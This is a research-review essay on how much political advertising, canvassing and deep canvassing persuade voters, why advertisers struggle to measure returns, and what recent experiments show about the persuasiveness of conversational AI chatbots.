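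In the best-known study, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, persuaded Texas Governor Rick Perry's campaign to randomize where and when about $2 million of its advertising ran. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, the campaign advertised in 20 media markets for three weeks in January 2006, and the researchers randomized the starting date in 18 of them. They also randomized how many television advertisements each market got in a given week. The main advertisement showed Texan landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry talked about being proud of the state. Every day, interviewers phoned a new sample of voters and asked about the candidates without mentioning the advertisements.

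Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the television advertisements aired. The effect was −0.17 points the following week. Radio advertisements had no significant effect.

J-PAL notes that a week of advertising at the maximum volume cost about $3 million, and that 5 pp of an electorate of 14 million is 700,000 people, so each added supporter cost less than $5. By that measure, television advertising is cheap and powerful. But the added support lasted only about a week, ten months before the general election. Advertising in the final week may not solve this problem, because when the Perry campaign's advertising ran closer to the election, its effect was no longer distinguishable from zero (last column of the table).

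Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that an early message makes a fact or issue prominent in people's minds for a while. Near the election, the news and both campaigns make every relevant consideration prominent, including the party label, so one more message adds nothing. Because the effects decay, the result can also depend on when voters are surveyed. A researcher who interviews voters the same evening will find persuasion that is gone two weeks later, but only persuasion that lasts until the vote helps the candidate.

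### Survey experiments on presidential advertisements

People in a survey experiment at least see the advertisement. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 such experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Some watched one or two current campaign advertisements, and the rest watched one for car insurance. Everybody then rated the candidates and said how they meant to vote. The experiments included 34,000 people and tested 49 advertisements, mostly attacks on Donald Trump.

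An advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7. That effect is not statistically significant and is consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 2 points. More than 90% of people shown a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one, so failure to notice the advertisements can't explain the result.

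Coppock and colleagues found little variation in the effects of political advertisements, which counts against the common defence that a small average conceals large effects on the right audience. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, independents were no easier to move than partisans, and people in closely fought states responded much like people elsewhere. The researchers did not examine personality or interest in politics, so they may have missed a responsive group.

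They estimate that the true effects of different advertisements on the vote vary with a standard deviation of about 2 pp, which they call small. It isn't very small compared with the average effect of 0.7 pp. An advertisement two standard deviations above the average would move the vote by nearly 5 pp among its viewers, at least for the few minutes until the survey. The estimate is rough, and a formal test could not rule out that all the advertisements were equally effective. But if the variation is real, a campaign that could recognize its best advertisements would do much better than the average suggests.

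Results like these probably overstate what happens outside a survey. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, point out that such studies isolate one message from "the chaotic din of real-world politics". But Coppock and colleagues measured only the effect of one extra viewing, and campaigns show their advertisements many times. If every viewing added 0.7 pp and none of the effect faded, ten more viewings would add 7 pp. Testing whether effects add up this way requires evidence from actual elections.

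### Advertising in actual elections

Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, studied the effects of advertising at the borders of television markets. American regulations assign nearly every county to one market, and campaigns buy advertising for whole markets. Two neighbouring counties in the same state can therefore see very different amounts of it, for reasons that have little to do with either county. Because this is a natural experiment, its conclusions assume that the neighbours don't differ in some other relevant way. The counties' measurable characteristics barely predicted which of them saw more advertising, which supports that assumption.

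Across the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, seeing about 22 more ads per person for one candidate than for the other widened that candidate's lead by about 0.5 percentage points (standard error about 0.07). That is equivalent to 0.25% of voters switching sides, less than half the effect that the survey experiments suggest for a single viewing. Outside experiments, people leave the room during commercials, and the effect of the ads they do watch has time to fade.

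The advertisements may not have persuaded anyone to switch candidates, however. Spenkuch and Toniatti examined the voting records of millions of people living near a market border. Overall turnout was the same on both sides of the border. But where the advertising favoured the Democrat, registered Democrats were more likely to vote relative to registered Republicans, typically by about 0.8 percentage points for every ten extra advertisements. This change in who voted is large enough to account for most or all of the effect on the result.

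Spenkuch and Toniatti calculate that television advertising affected about 2.2 million decisions in the 2008 presidential election, including decisions about whether to vote. The two campaigns spent $366 million on it, or about $170 per decision. Many of these effects offset each other. If Barack Obama had advertised only as much as John McCain, his lead would have shrunk by a little over half a million votes, too few to change the result.

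In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment on the total effect of online political advertising, not just its marginal effect. With Meta's cooperation, they removed every political advertisement from the feeds of a random share of participants for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The experiment covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, about three quarters of whom completed the final survey. Participants knew that their feeds might change but not that the study concerned advertising.

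Facebook users who kept their political advertisements saw an average of 23 a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on people's political knowledge, opinions of the candidates, hostility to the other party, donations or turnout. The experiment rules out effects on turnout larger than about 0.7 percentage points. Removing only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data on individuals seemed to raise the vote for Trump slightly. Allcott and colleagues attribute this to chance, because the result was not significant after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, and because removing all political advertisements did not have the same effect.

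Their result is less discouraging for advertisers than it sounds. Over the six weeks, the presidential advertisements gained the viewer's own party an estimated 2 net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. (A voter who switches sides counts as two net votes.) The advertising cost about $1.39 per person, so the top of the interval is about 30 net votes per $1,000. Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate for television works out at six. Facebook advertising could therefore have been several times as cost-effective as television without the experiment detecting it.

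Only 26% of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw were meant to persuade, while 46% were requests for donations. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's advertisements, and undecided voters saw fewer advertisements than decided voters did. The experiment is good evidence about what political advertising on Facebook did in 2020, but weaker evidence about how it could affect undecided voters or the other party's supporters.

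Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied a programme in the same election that did target 2 million voters whom the campaign considered persuadable and not very well informed. The $8.9 million programme spent eight months showing social media advertisements against Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. Average turnout didn't change, but the effect on turnout differed with how likely each person was to support Trump, which resembles the pattern at the television borders. Because ballots are secret, the turnout records can't show whether anybody changed candidates.

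### Why general elections are hard to move

Either a general limit on persuasion or the peculiar conditions of an American general election would explain all of these weak effects. The experiments provide several ways to distinguish between these explanations.

Party loyalty is the most obvious of those conditions. Campaigns do seem to persuade in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and on ballot measures, which have no party label. In Philadelphia, Working America's canvassing still had an estimated effect of about 9 pp in the last week before the primary, though the estimate was by then too imprecise to exclude zero. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassers talked to voters about the candidates for president and senator, with no clear effect, and then left leaflets about two other races. The leaflet moved support by roughly 9 pp in a state Supreme Court race,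 where the ballot showed no parties, and by less than 4 pp in the race for governor. Some people may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey, so the size of these effects is doubtful, but the difference between the races fits the theory.

Voters could also be hard to move because they already know what the campaign is telling them. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) tested this explanation against blind party loyalty during the 2020 presidential race, when voters were much more familiar with Trump, the sitting president, than with Biden. In four survey experiments with 113,742 people and 291 messages, information was more persuasive when it concerned the candidate people knew less about. People who simply followed their party should have ignored information about either candidate. The result suggests that many partisans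 would respond to something new, although the experiments don't show how long the changes lasted.

An experiment from 2008 fits this explanation. Before a Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find supporters of abortion rights, many of whom did not realize that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view. Close to the election, mail correcting this mistake raised the vote for his opponent by 3.9 percentage points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). Such opportunities are rare. This one required a senator who disagreed with the state on an issue people care about, and the group had to know each recipient's opinion, which most voters never give to a pollster.

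Saturation could explain small effects separately from voters' prior knowledge, because one more leaflet may add little even if the first few worked well. The evidence for this is mixed at best. Most voters in Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments had no other persuasive visit, so the canvasser was usually the first. Neither Coppock and colleagues nor Spenkuch and Toniatti found a clear sign that advertisements work less well in states already full of them. Voters who have never spoken to a canvasser can still be saturated with information about the candidates, but that is the explanation from prior knowledge again.

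The other side's messages can't be cancelling out strong effects in these experiments, because each experiment varies only one side's messages and the rival doesn't know which voters receive them. But rival messages can still weaken each other. In laboratory work that Kalla and Broockman review, a one-sided way of presenting an issue loses much or all of its effect on people who have heard both sides. The field experiments therefore measure persuasion when the other side is also campaigning, and provide little evidence about the effect of an unopposed persuader.

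The United States may also be an unusually hard place to persuade voters. In *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, Le Pennec and Pons (2019) compared what people in ten countries said before an election with how they reported voting afterwards. Across 62 elections, between 17% and 29% of voters made up their minds in the last two months. According to *Study finds political campaigns may change the choices of voters* (2023), the share who changed their minds in that period was much smaller in the United States than in every other democracy in the sample. Surveys like these can't separate the effect of campaign messages from that of news, debates or conversations with friends. But they do show that many voters are open to changing their minds late in a campaign, and that such voters are comparatively rare in the United States, where researchers have run most of the experiments.

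In high-profile contests between parties, the experiments rule out large average effects from ordinary contact shortly before the vote, but smaller effects can still matter in a close race. Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a percentage point. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that late contact moves 0.13% of the people it reaches from one candidate to the other. If a campaign had reached every voter in Georgia, an effect of that size would have changed the margin by 0.26 percentage points, enough to reverse the result. No affordable experiment could distinguish that effect from zero. The visibility premise therefore holds only for large effects, and a campaign in a close race has good reason to pay for small ones.

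### Finding the persuadable voters

Working America eventually had some success in the 2016 general election by using its experiments to decide whom to visit. Its early experiment in North Carolina included a leaflet attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which public toilets transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond well to the leaflet and white voters badly, which the organization had not expected. It took many white voters off its list, and in the final weeks the leaflet's average effect was more likely to be positive. It made a similar adjustment in Ohio, where its later visits appeared to gain 2.75 percentage points in the presidential race (interval 0.30 to 5.20).

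In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), a brief for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman put the benefit higher. In one state's presidential race, they report, targeting based on experiments brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. In another state the figure was 9.3. They are more cautious in their longer paper. The visits in the final weeks were not randomized, and the average effect of the conversations across the presidential and Senate races in both states was less than 1 percentage point and indistinguishable from zero. The method may well work, but it requires a large experiment months before the election, and Kalla and Broockman found that it identifies persuadable groups only in some elections.

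French voters proved easier to persuade. For the 2012 presidential election, the Socialist Party organized the largest door-to-door campaign Europe had seen. J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France* reports that around 80,000 volunteers knocked on five million doors, or about 60 each. National trainers taught the organizers, who trained the volunteers to hold a discussion and not just recite a message. The conversations usually lasted three to five minutes. Volunteers left a leaflet after each one and wherever nobody answered.

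The economist Vincent Pons (2018), in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*, evaluated the campaign by randomly choosing which precincts the volunteers visited. The sample covered 4,674 precincts with about 5 million voters. Because France counts votes by precinct, Pons could use official results instead of survey answers. The visits did not change turnout, but they raised the first-round vote for François Hollande, the Socialist candidate, and accounted for about a quarter of his winning margin in the second round. The effect persisted in later elections.

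The effect of door-to-door visits for Hollande in France is hard to reconcile with a general limit on persuasion, since it came from short talks with strangers in a national election between parties. But it doesn't show that the same visits would work in the United States. Utah Policy's *Does door-to-door campaigning work?* reports that Pons noted that most of these voters had never been visited by a canvasser, so novelty may have helped, and that France has more than two main parties. A French voter could switch to Hollande in the first round from another party on the same side of politics.

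### Deep canvassing

The most durable effects come from deep canvassing, a slower kind of conversation in which the canvasser mostly asks questions and listens, and both people tell stories from their own lives. An early paper in *Science* reported lasting success with a similar approach, and the journal retracted it in May 2015. The paper's first author, Michael LaCour, denied wrongdoing but could not produce the original data.

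Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, then tested the method properly. According to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, they chose South Florida because Miami-Dade County had recently passed an ordinance protecting transgender people from discrimination, and local activists feared a backlash. Volunteers and staff from two gay and transgender organizations did the canvassing.

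1. The canvasser told the voter that the ordinance might come up for a vote and asked for the voter's opinion.
2. The canvasser asked the voter to explain that opinion, without arguing against it.
3. They watched a short video with arguments from both sides.
4. The canvasser asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different, and often told a similar story in return.
5. The canvasser invited the voter to consider whether a transgender person might have felt the same way.
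6. At the end, the voter said whether the conversation had changed their mind, and why.

Each visit took about ten minutes. The study covered 56 canvassers and 501 voters, with a comparison group that had a conversation about recycling instead. The visits improved feelings towards transgender people by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the improvement was still there three months later. Chipman (2016), writing for Stanford's business school, adds that support for laws against discrimination also rose. The effect of the Texas television campaign, by comparison, disappeared within about a week.

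A single experiment with 501 people can easily overestimate an effect, and larger trials found smaller ones. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman report three further experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. In the first, conversations that relied on arguments alone had no effect, but otherwise identical conversations that included an exchange of personal stories changed attitudes by 0.08 SD, and the change lasted at least four months. The effects in the other two were 0.08 and 0.04 SD.

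On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 0.08 SD would correspond to about 4 percentage points. That is small compared with the 2016 result but large compared with the effects of advertising, especially since it lasted for months on subjects where people are thought to resist changing their minds. However, all of these experiments concerned prejudice and policy, so they don't establish that a personal story can get someone to switch from one party's candidate to another's shortly before an election.

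The cost of canvassing is mostly labour. With an effect of 4 percentage points, a canvasser needs 25 conversations to gain one lasting supporter. That takes about four hours of talking, excluding training, walking and knocking on doors that nobody opens. If a canvasser earns $15 an hour, the talking time in each conversation costs $2.50, which would buy about 100 impressions at the average price that Allcott and colleagues report for political advertisements.

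Conversation can still cost less than advertising when measured per supporter rather than per person reached. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite estimates that canvassing and volunteer phone banks bring a supporter to the polls for about $30 to $50, compared with their own estimate of $170 for television, but add that such methods are "inherently limited in scale". A campaign with another $10 million can spend it on television advertising within days, but it can't recruit and train thousands of patient listeners that quickly. Past campaigns had techniques with larger and longer-lasting effects than advertisements, but these remained rare because each conversation took so much human time.

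## Whether advertisers and campaigns know what works

A firm can follow the rule of advertising until the last dollar just pays for itself only if it knows how much a dollar of advertising brings in. The discovery premise assumes that advertisers know this. But even large retailers mostly can't tell whether their advertising makes money, and it should be easier for them than for political campaigns, because retailers can count their sales while ballots are secret.

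### Small effects in noisy sales

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms advertised online through Yahoo. In each one, the researchers compared purchases by people who got the advertisements with purchases by a random group who did not. For the retailers, these included purchases in physical shops.

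The typical retailer's campaign lasted two weeks and cost $0.14 per person. People spent an average of $7 with the retailer in that time. The standard deviation was $75 because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as margin, the campaign has to raise sales by $0.28 per person to break even and by $0.35 to earn a 25% return on its cost. An extra $0.35 is a 5% rise in sales, which would be a large effect for two weeks of online advertising but is tiny compared with the $75 standard deviation.

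An experiment can detect an effect only if the effect is well above the standard error, which is the size of gap that chance alone typically produces. With *n* people in each group, the ratio between the two is

*t* = (effect ÷ SD) × √(*n*/2)

With a million people in each group, the ratio is (0.35 ÷ 75) × √500,000, or 3.3, and the experiment would very probably detect the advertisements' effect. With 100,000 in each group, the ratio is only about 1, and Lewis and Rao calculate that the experiment would miss the effect 74% of the time. The table shows how many people the retailer would need for a ratio of 3.

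| What the retailer wants to distinguish | Difference in sales per person | People needed in both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| A 25% return from no effect at all | $0.35 | 1.7 million |
| A 25% return from breaking even | $0.07 | 41 million |
| A 10% return from breaking even | $0.028 | 258 million |

In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, the published version of the paper, Lewis and Rao (2015) reported that the median confidence interval for the return on investment in the 25 experiments was more than 100 percentage points wide. A campaign that broke even could easily have appeared to lose half its cost or make a 50% profit. Only three of the experiments were big enough to distinguish reliably between a 50% return and breaking even. The first row of the table is the easiest to satisfy, but a firm setting next year's budget needs an answer to one of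 the others. The last row would require an experiment on roughly the entire adult population of the United States.

### Comparing viewers with non-viewers

Many firms don't run experiments. They compare people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't, which is misleading because advertisers deliberately target likely buyers. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an advertisement costs half a cent to show and a sale earns $30, so the advertisement pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If 5.5% of the targeted people would buy the product without seeing the advertisement, compared with 5% of other people, the difference is one person in 200, or 30 times the effect the firm is trying to measure.

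In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that supplies data to advertisers, recommended this comparison in the *Harvard Business Review* as straightforward. He reported that online advertising had improved results by 300%. Lewis and Rao reply with the market-efficiency argument that, if advertising worked that well, its price should have been at least ten times higher.

Better data might solve the problem, since an analyst who knows enough about each person can compare viewers with similar non-viewers. Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) began testing this idea on 15 Facebook experiments with between 2 million and 150 million users each. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) ran a much larger test in *Close Enough?*, using 663 randomized experiments at Facebook. They set aside the experiments' comparison groups and tried to reproduce the experimental results using modern statistical methods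 and more than 5,000 facts about each user.

The non-experimental methods were very inaccurate. For outcomes close to a purchase, the experiments showed a median increase of 6%, and the non-experimental estimates were typically off by 62 percentage points. For outcomes further from a purchase, the median increase was 28% and the typical error was 115 points. Few advertisers have better data than this, so a firm that relies on such methods can greatly misjudge the effect of its advertising.

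eBay seems to have been in this position. It paid search engines to place its links above the ordinary results until Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) tested their effect in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. For searches that included eBay's name, such as "tablet computer ebay", the paid links had no measurable short-term benefit. When eBay stopped paying for them, most people who would have clicked on them clicked on the free link further down instead.

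For other searches, eBay varied its advertising at random between regions. Lewis and Rao report that paid links accounted for 0.44% of sales, with a confidence interval from −0.77% to 1.66%. eBay lost an estimated 68 cents of every dollar it spent, and even the top of the interval implies a profit of only 16 cents. Blake and colleagues found that the advertisements influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway. eBay could count clicks and purchases every day, yet it drew the wrong conclusion from them about a budget of tens of millions of dollars.

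### Television and display advertising

Television advertisers may be doing even worse. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) studied 288 large American brands of packaged goods in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*. Firms buy most television advertising well in advance and often in bulk, so differences in how much of an advertisement each city sees in a given week are partly accidental. They used these differences to estimate the effect on weekly shop sales, after adjusting for the season, national trends and lasting differences between shops. This isn't a randomized experiment, but a second analysis of counties on either side of television-market borders gave nearly identical results.

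The median advertising elasticity was 0.014, so a typical brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more. Two thirds of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Surveys of earlier research had reported averages above 0.15, though some of that difference probably comes from publication bias toward positive findings. A series of experiments from the 1980s, which probably avoided this bias, found an elasticity of 0.05 for established products. Under the budgeting rule Wright recommends, a brand with an elasticity of 0.014 should spend 1.4% of its gross profit on advertising rather than 11%.

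Most of the brands were spending far too much. If a manufacturer's margin is 30%, the median brand got back about 12 cents of the last dollar it spent on advertising in a given week, whereas competition was supposed to push that return down to a dollar. Only 12% of brands made a profit on that week's advertising. About a third of brands did better with their whole year's advertising than with none. That estimate is much less certain, and Shapiro and colleagues think more brands might benefit from advertising if they did less of it.

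Online display advertising, the banners and pictures on web pages, has a somewhat better record. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) compiled 432 experiments on Google's advertising network, averaging more than 4 million users each. For most of them, Google simulated its advertising auction to identify which people in the comparison group would have seen the advertisement. The researchers could then compare them with the people who did see it, and leave out everyone the campaign would never have reached.

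The median campaign increased visits to the advertiser's website by 17% and "conversions" (purchases, sign-ups and similar actions) by 8%. Only 53 of the 184 campaigns with data on conversions had a significantly positive effect, but this is far more than chance would produce. The advertisements clearly work, but on very few people. If one person in 1,000 would have bought the product anyway, an 8% increase is one extra buyer for every 12,500 people who see the advertisement. *Inferno* (Johnson, 2023), a guide to running such experiments, calls the effects of display advertising tiny.

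The middle 90% of campaigns ranged from a 9% fall in conversions to an 83% rise. Some of this spread must be noise, because few advertisements drive customers away, and the same noise will have inflated some of the highest results. The advertisers may also have been better at advertising than most, since they had asked to take part and had medium or large budgets.

### Why firms keep overspending

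An advertiser who misjudges a campaign may never find out, whereas a trader who misjudges a share finds out from its price, so advertisers are under little pressure to correct their mistakes. Lewis and Rao looked for signs of this among similar companies and found that the share of revenue they spent on advertising often differed more than fivefold. The online broker ETrade spent 12.6% of its revenue on advertising, while TD Ameritrade, with a similar business and the same profit margin, spent about a seventh of that share. Lewis and Rao don't regard this as conclusive, since the two firms could have had good reasons for different strategies, but it is hard to see how both budgets could have been close to the best one.

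The firms are unlikely to know something the researchers don't, since Shapiro and colleagues used the same commercial data that firms can buy. Based on conversations with managers, the researchers suggest that some fear for their careers if anyone shows that their campaigns lose money. They suggest that others start from the conventional belief that advertising works and reasonably give it more weight than one noisy result. Lewis and Rao add that an employee whose bonus depends on what the boss thinks of a campaign has an incentive to report good results and withhold bad ones.

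Firms can learn, though. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe tests between 1962 and 1964 in which the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied the amount of advertising across markets. Sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, so the company cut its advertising in most markets. This odd result suggests the tests were not very reliable, but the company was at least willing to act on bad news about its advertising.

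### What campaigns know

Political campaigns have less evidence than advertisers about what works. They seldom observe how anyone voted, and most close down after election day. Lewis and Rao cite figures implying that if a candidate's online ads had no effect, the campaign would need an experiment on 400,000 people to rule out that the ads were winning votes at $50 each. Many candidates run in places with fewer voters than that.

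Campaigns therefore rely heavily on professional judgment. Broockman, Kalla, Caballero and Easton (2024) tested that judgment in *Political Practitioners Poorly Predict Which Messages Persuade the Public*. They measured the effects of 172 political messages in survey experiments with about 67,000 people, then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and more than 21,000 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance. The practitioners were more realistic about how small the average effect would be, but after allowing for that, they were not meaningfully better than the public at predicting which messages were more persuasive.

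Campaigns don't seem to correct such errors much with experience. In *Campaign Styles*, Limbocker and You (2020) found that congressional candidates tend to divide their budgets in much the same way from one election to the next. A candidate who has won can easily credit whatever the campaign happened to spend money on. This habit suggests that candidates aren't searching hard for better techniques, though it doesn't prove that they are spending badly.

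Some campaigns now test their messages before using them. Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed the testing company Swayable's archive from the 2018 and 2020 American elections. It contained 146 experiments by 51 campaigns, which tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The archive was complete, so nobody had filtered out the failures. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by a small but useful amount, and popular theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive did little to help predict which would do best.

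A made-up example shows what testing can add. A campaign has five advertisements that move the vote by an average of 1 pp among viewers, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 pp. The best of five is typically about 1.16 standard deviations above the average, so a campaign that could identify it would gain nearly 1.6 pp instead of 1, almost 60% more, for the added cost of a survey. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the test will sometimes pick the wrong advertisement. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the benefit of testing goes mainly to campaigns with enough money to show the winning advertisement widely.

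Message testing has given campaigns a cheap way to improve their persuasion, and many were slow to adopt it, which counts against the discovery premise. But the improvement is a fraction of an already small effect, and even the campaigns that tested their messages found none that converts large numbers of voters.

### Whether a strong technique could go unnoticed

Even if firms can waste most of a television budget without noticing, they are less likely to miss a technique that works extremely well, because larger effects are easier to detect. The number of people an experiment needs falls with the square of the effect, so an advertisement ten times as strong as the retailer's profitable one needs a hundredth as many people, or about 17,000. The margin of error was at most 18% of the firm's sales or new accounts in each of Lewis and Rao's 25 experiments, so an advertisement that raised sales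 by half would have stood out in any of them.

But an experiment can only detect a technique that somebody tries. Noise also makes a strong technique hard to find if it is built from many small refinements. If each refinement makes an advertisement 10% more effective, twenty of them would make it nearly seven times as effective. The first would add 3.5 cents per person to the retailer's 35 cents, and detecting that would take about 165 million people. The retailer can't tell good refinements from bad ones by looking at sales, and may never get past the first few.

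An advertiser could look at clicks or visits instead, which are less noisy, but refinements that increase clicks don't necessarily increase sales. Johnson and colleagues found that in the Google experiments, a campaign that raised visits by 10% typically raised conversions by only about 5%. The premise that advertisers would have discovered what works is therefore fairly safe for a single dramatic trick and much weaker for a method that someone has to build up gradually.

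The studies that undermine the premise also measure the effects of advertising directly, and those effects are small. These measurements are evidence that ordinary advertising is weak, whether or not advertisers are competent. But they cover only what firms did, mostly for established brands. The market-efficiency argument was appealing because it also seemed to cover techniques nobody has measured, on the grounds that someone would already have found any that worked well. That part of the argument depends on competent persuaders, and most of the persuaders in these studies were not competent enough to support it.

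### Direct-response marketing

Direct-response marketers get much faster feedback, because their advertisements, such as junk mail and online sales ads, ask people to order, call or click straight away, and the seller can count the replies. In the comments on Barnes's essay, one reader argued that this kind of marketing is an exception to advertising's poor record, because marketers constantly test one version against another (A/B testing) and see the results in their revenue. On this view, the disappointing studies are about brand advertising, which tries to create a general impression. Another reader replied that the Google experiments had counted purchases and sign-ups, which are direct responses, and had still found small effects. Asked for evidence, the first reader pointed to the industry's long history of testing but did not name a study.

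The first reader has a point about the scope of the research. Lewis and Rao acknowledge that their conclusions may not apply to direct-response television, new products or small firms. The reader is also right about the history, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow trace back to 1912, when a man named Shryer published response rates for a mail-order business whose classified advertisements each carried a code for customers to quote.

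Counting replies to an ad doesn't show how many of the customers who replied would have bought anyway. eBay made this mistake when it counted clicks on its ads. Randomly assigning people to see one of two versions shows which version gets more replies, but advertisers also need a third group that sees no ad to learn whether either version is worth paying for.

In one of the randomized studies that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review, a women's clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogs over eight months and others 12. The extra five raised purchases by 5% among frequent customers and by 14% among infrequent ones. These effects are larger than those of most television advertising, but still modest. Marketers of this kind get some of the best feedback in the business, so if constant testing led to cheap and powerful persuasion, they should have been the first to achieve it.

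The closest thing to a counterexample is an experiment in which a South African lender varied the letters it sent to offer its customers loans. Some changes, such as adding a comparison with competitors, made no large difference. But changing the picture, which costs almost nothing, had a large effect on how many people took out a loan. Because these people were already the lender's customers, the experiment is weak evidence that a picture could persuade somebody with no interest in borrowing.

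## How persuasive AI is once a conversation begins

Deep canvassing stayed rare because each conversation took a person's time. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold a conversation without a canvasser. Since 2025, several large experiments have measured how much these conversations persuade people who agree to take part. They are survey experiments, so in Zaller's terms they measure whether people accept a message, and reveal little about whether it would reach them in ordinary life.

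### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), collected 76,977 responses from British adults, most of whom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with the model for about nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

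The average conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's side, and 15.2 points if they had disagreed at the start. These are points on the rating scale, although the paper calls them percentage points. A gain of 10 means that the average rating rose by 10, not that 10% of people changed sides.

The study varied several features of the chatbots at random to see which ones mattered.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
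|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |

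The result in the first row is disputed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample and found that conversation had the same advantage with two different models, so their result is probably closer to the truth.

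A model's size affects its persuasiveness less than what developers do to it after its initial training. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the study's predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Among commercial models, the larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive.

For the method in the fourth row, the researchers trained a model to predict which reply would persuade best, using 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how much each participant's opinion had changed. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. An organization therefore doesn't need the most advanced AI to have a persuasive chatbot.

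Noisy data is also less of an obstacle to discovering what works in AI conversations than in advertising. Sales vary too much for a retailer to tell whether a small refinement to an advertisement helps. Researchers who ask for people's opinions immediately before and after a conversation can detect a two-point improvement in persuasion with a few thousand participants, and can then build on it. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected the combinations of model, training and instructions they expected to persuade best, the conversations moved people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. Tailoring the argument to the individual contributed little to these effects.

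### Voters and campaign advertisements

Participants had perhaps barely considered many of the 707 issues, and a presidential vote should be harder to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could move one in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans discussed the presidential election with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations had three rounds of messages, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), and the chatbot had instructions to stay respectful and factual.

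The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a scale from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.5 points according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, or 2.3 according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Effects on views of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs also reached double digits.

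This pattern resembles that of conventional campaigns, where ballot measures are easier to influence than party contests and American voters are unusually settled. The timing is more surprising, because the Canadian experiment took place in the last week before the election and the Polish one in the last two weeks, when ordinary contact has almost no effect on American voters. But Lin and colleagues measured opinions right after the conversation, which usually gives larger effects than a survey some days later.

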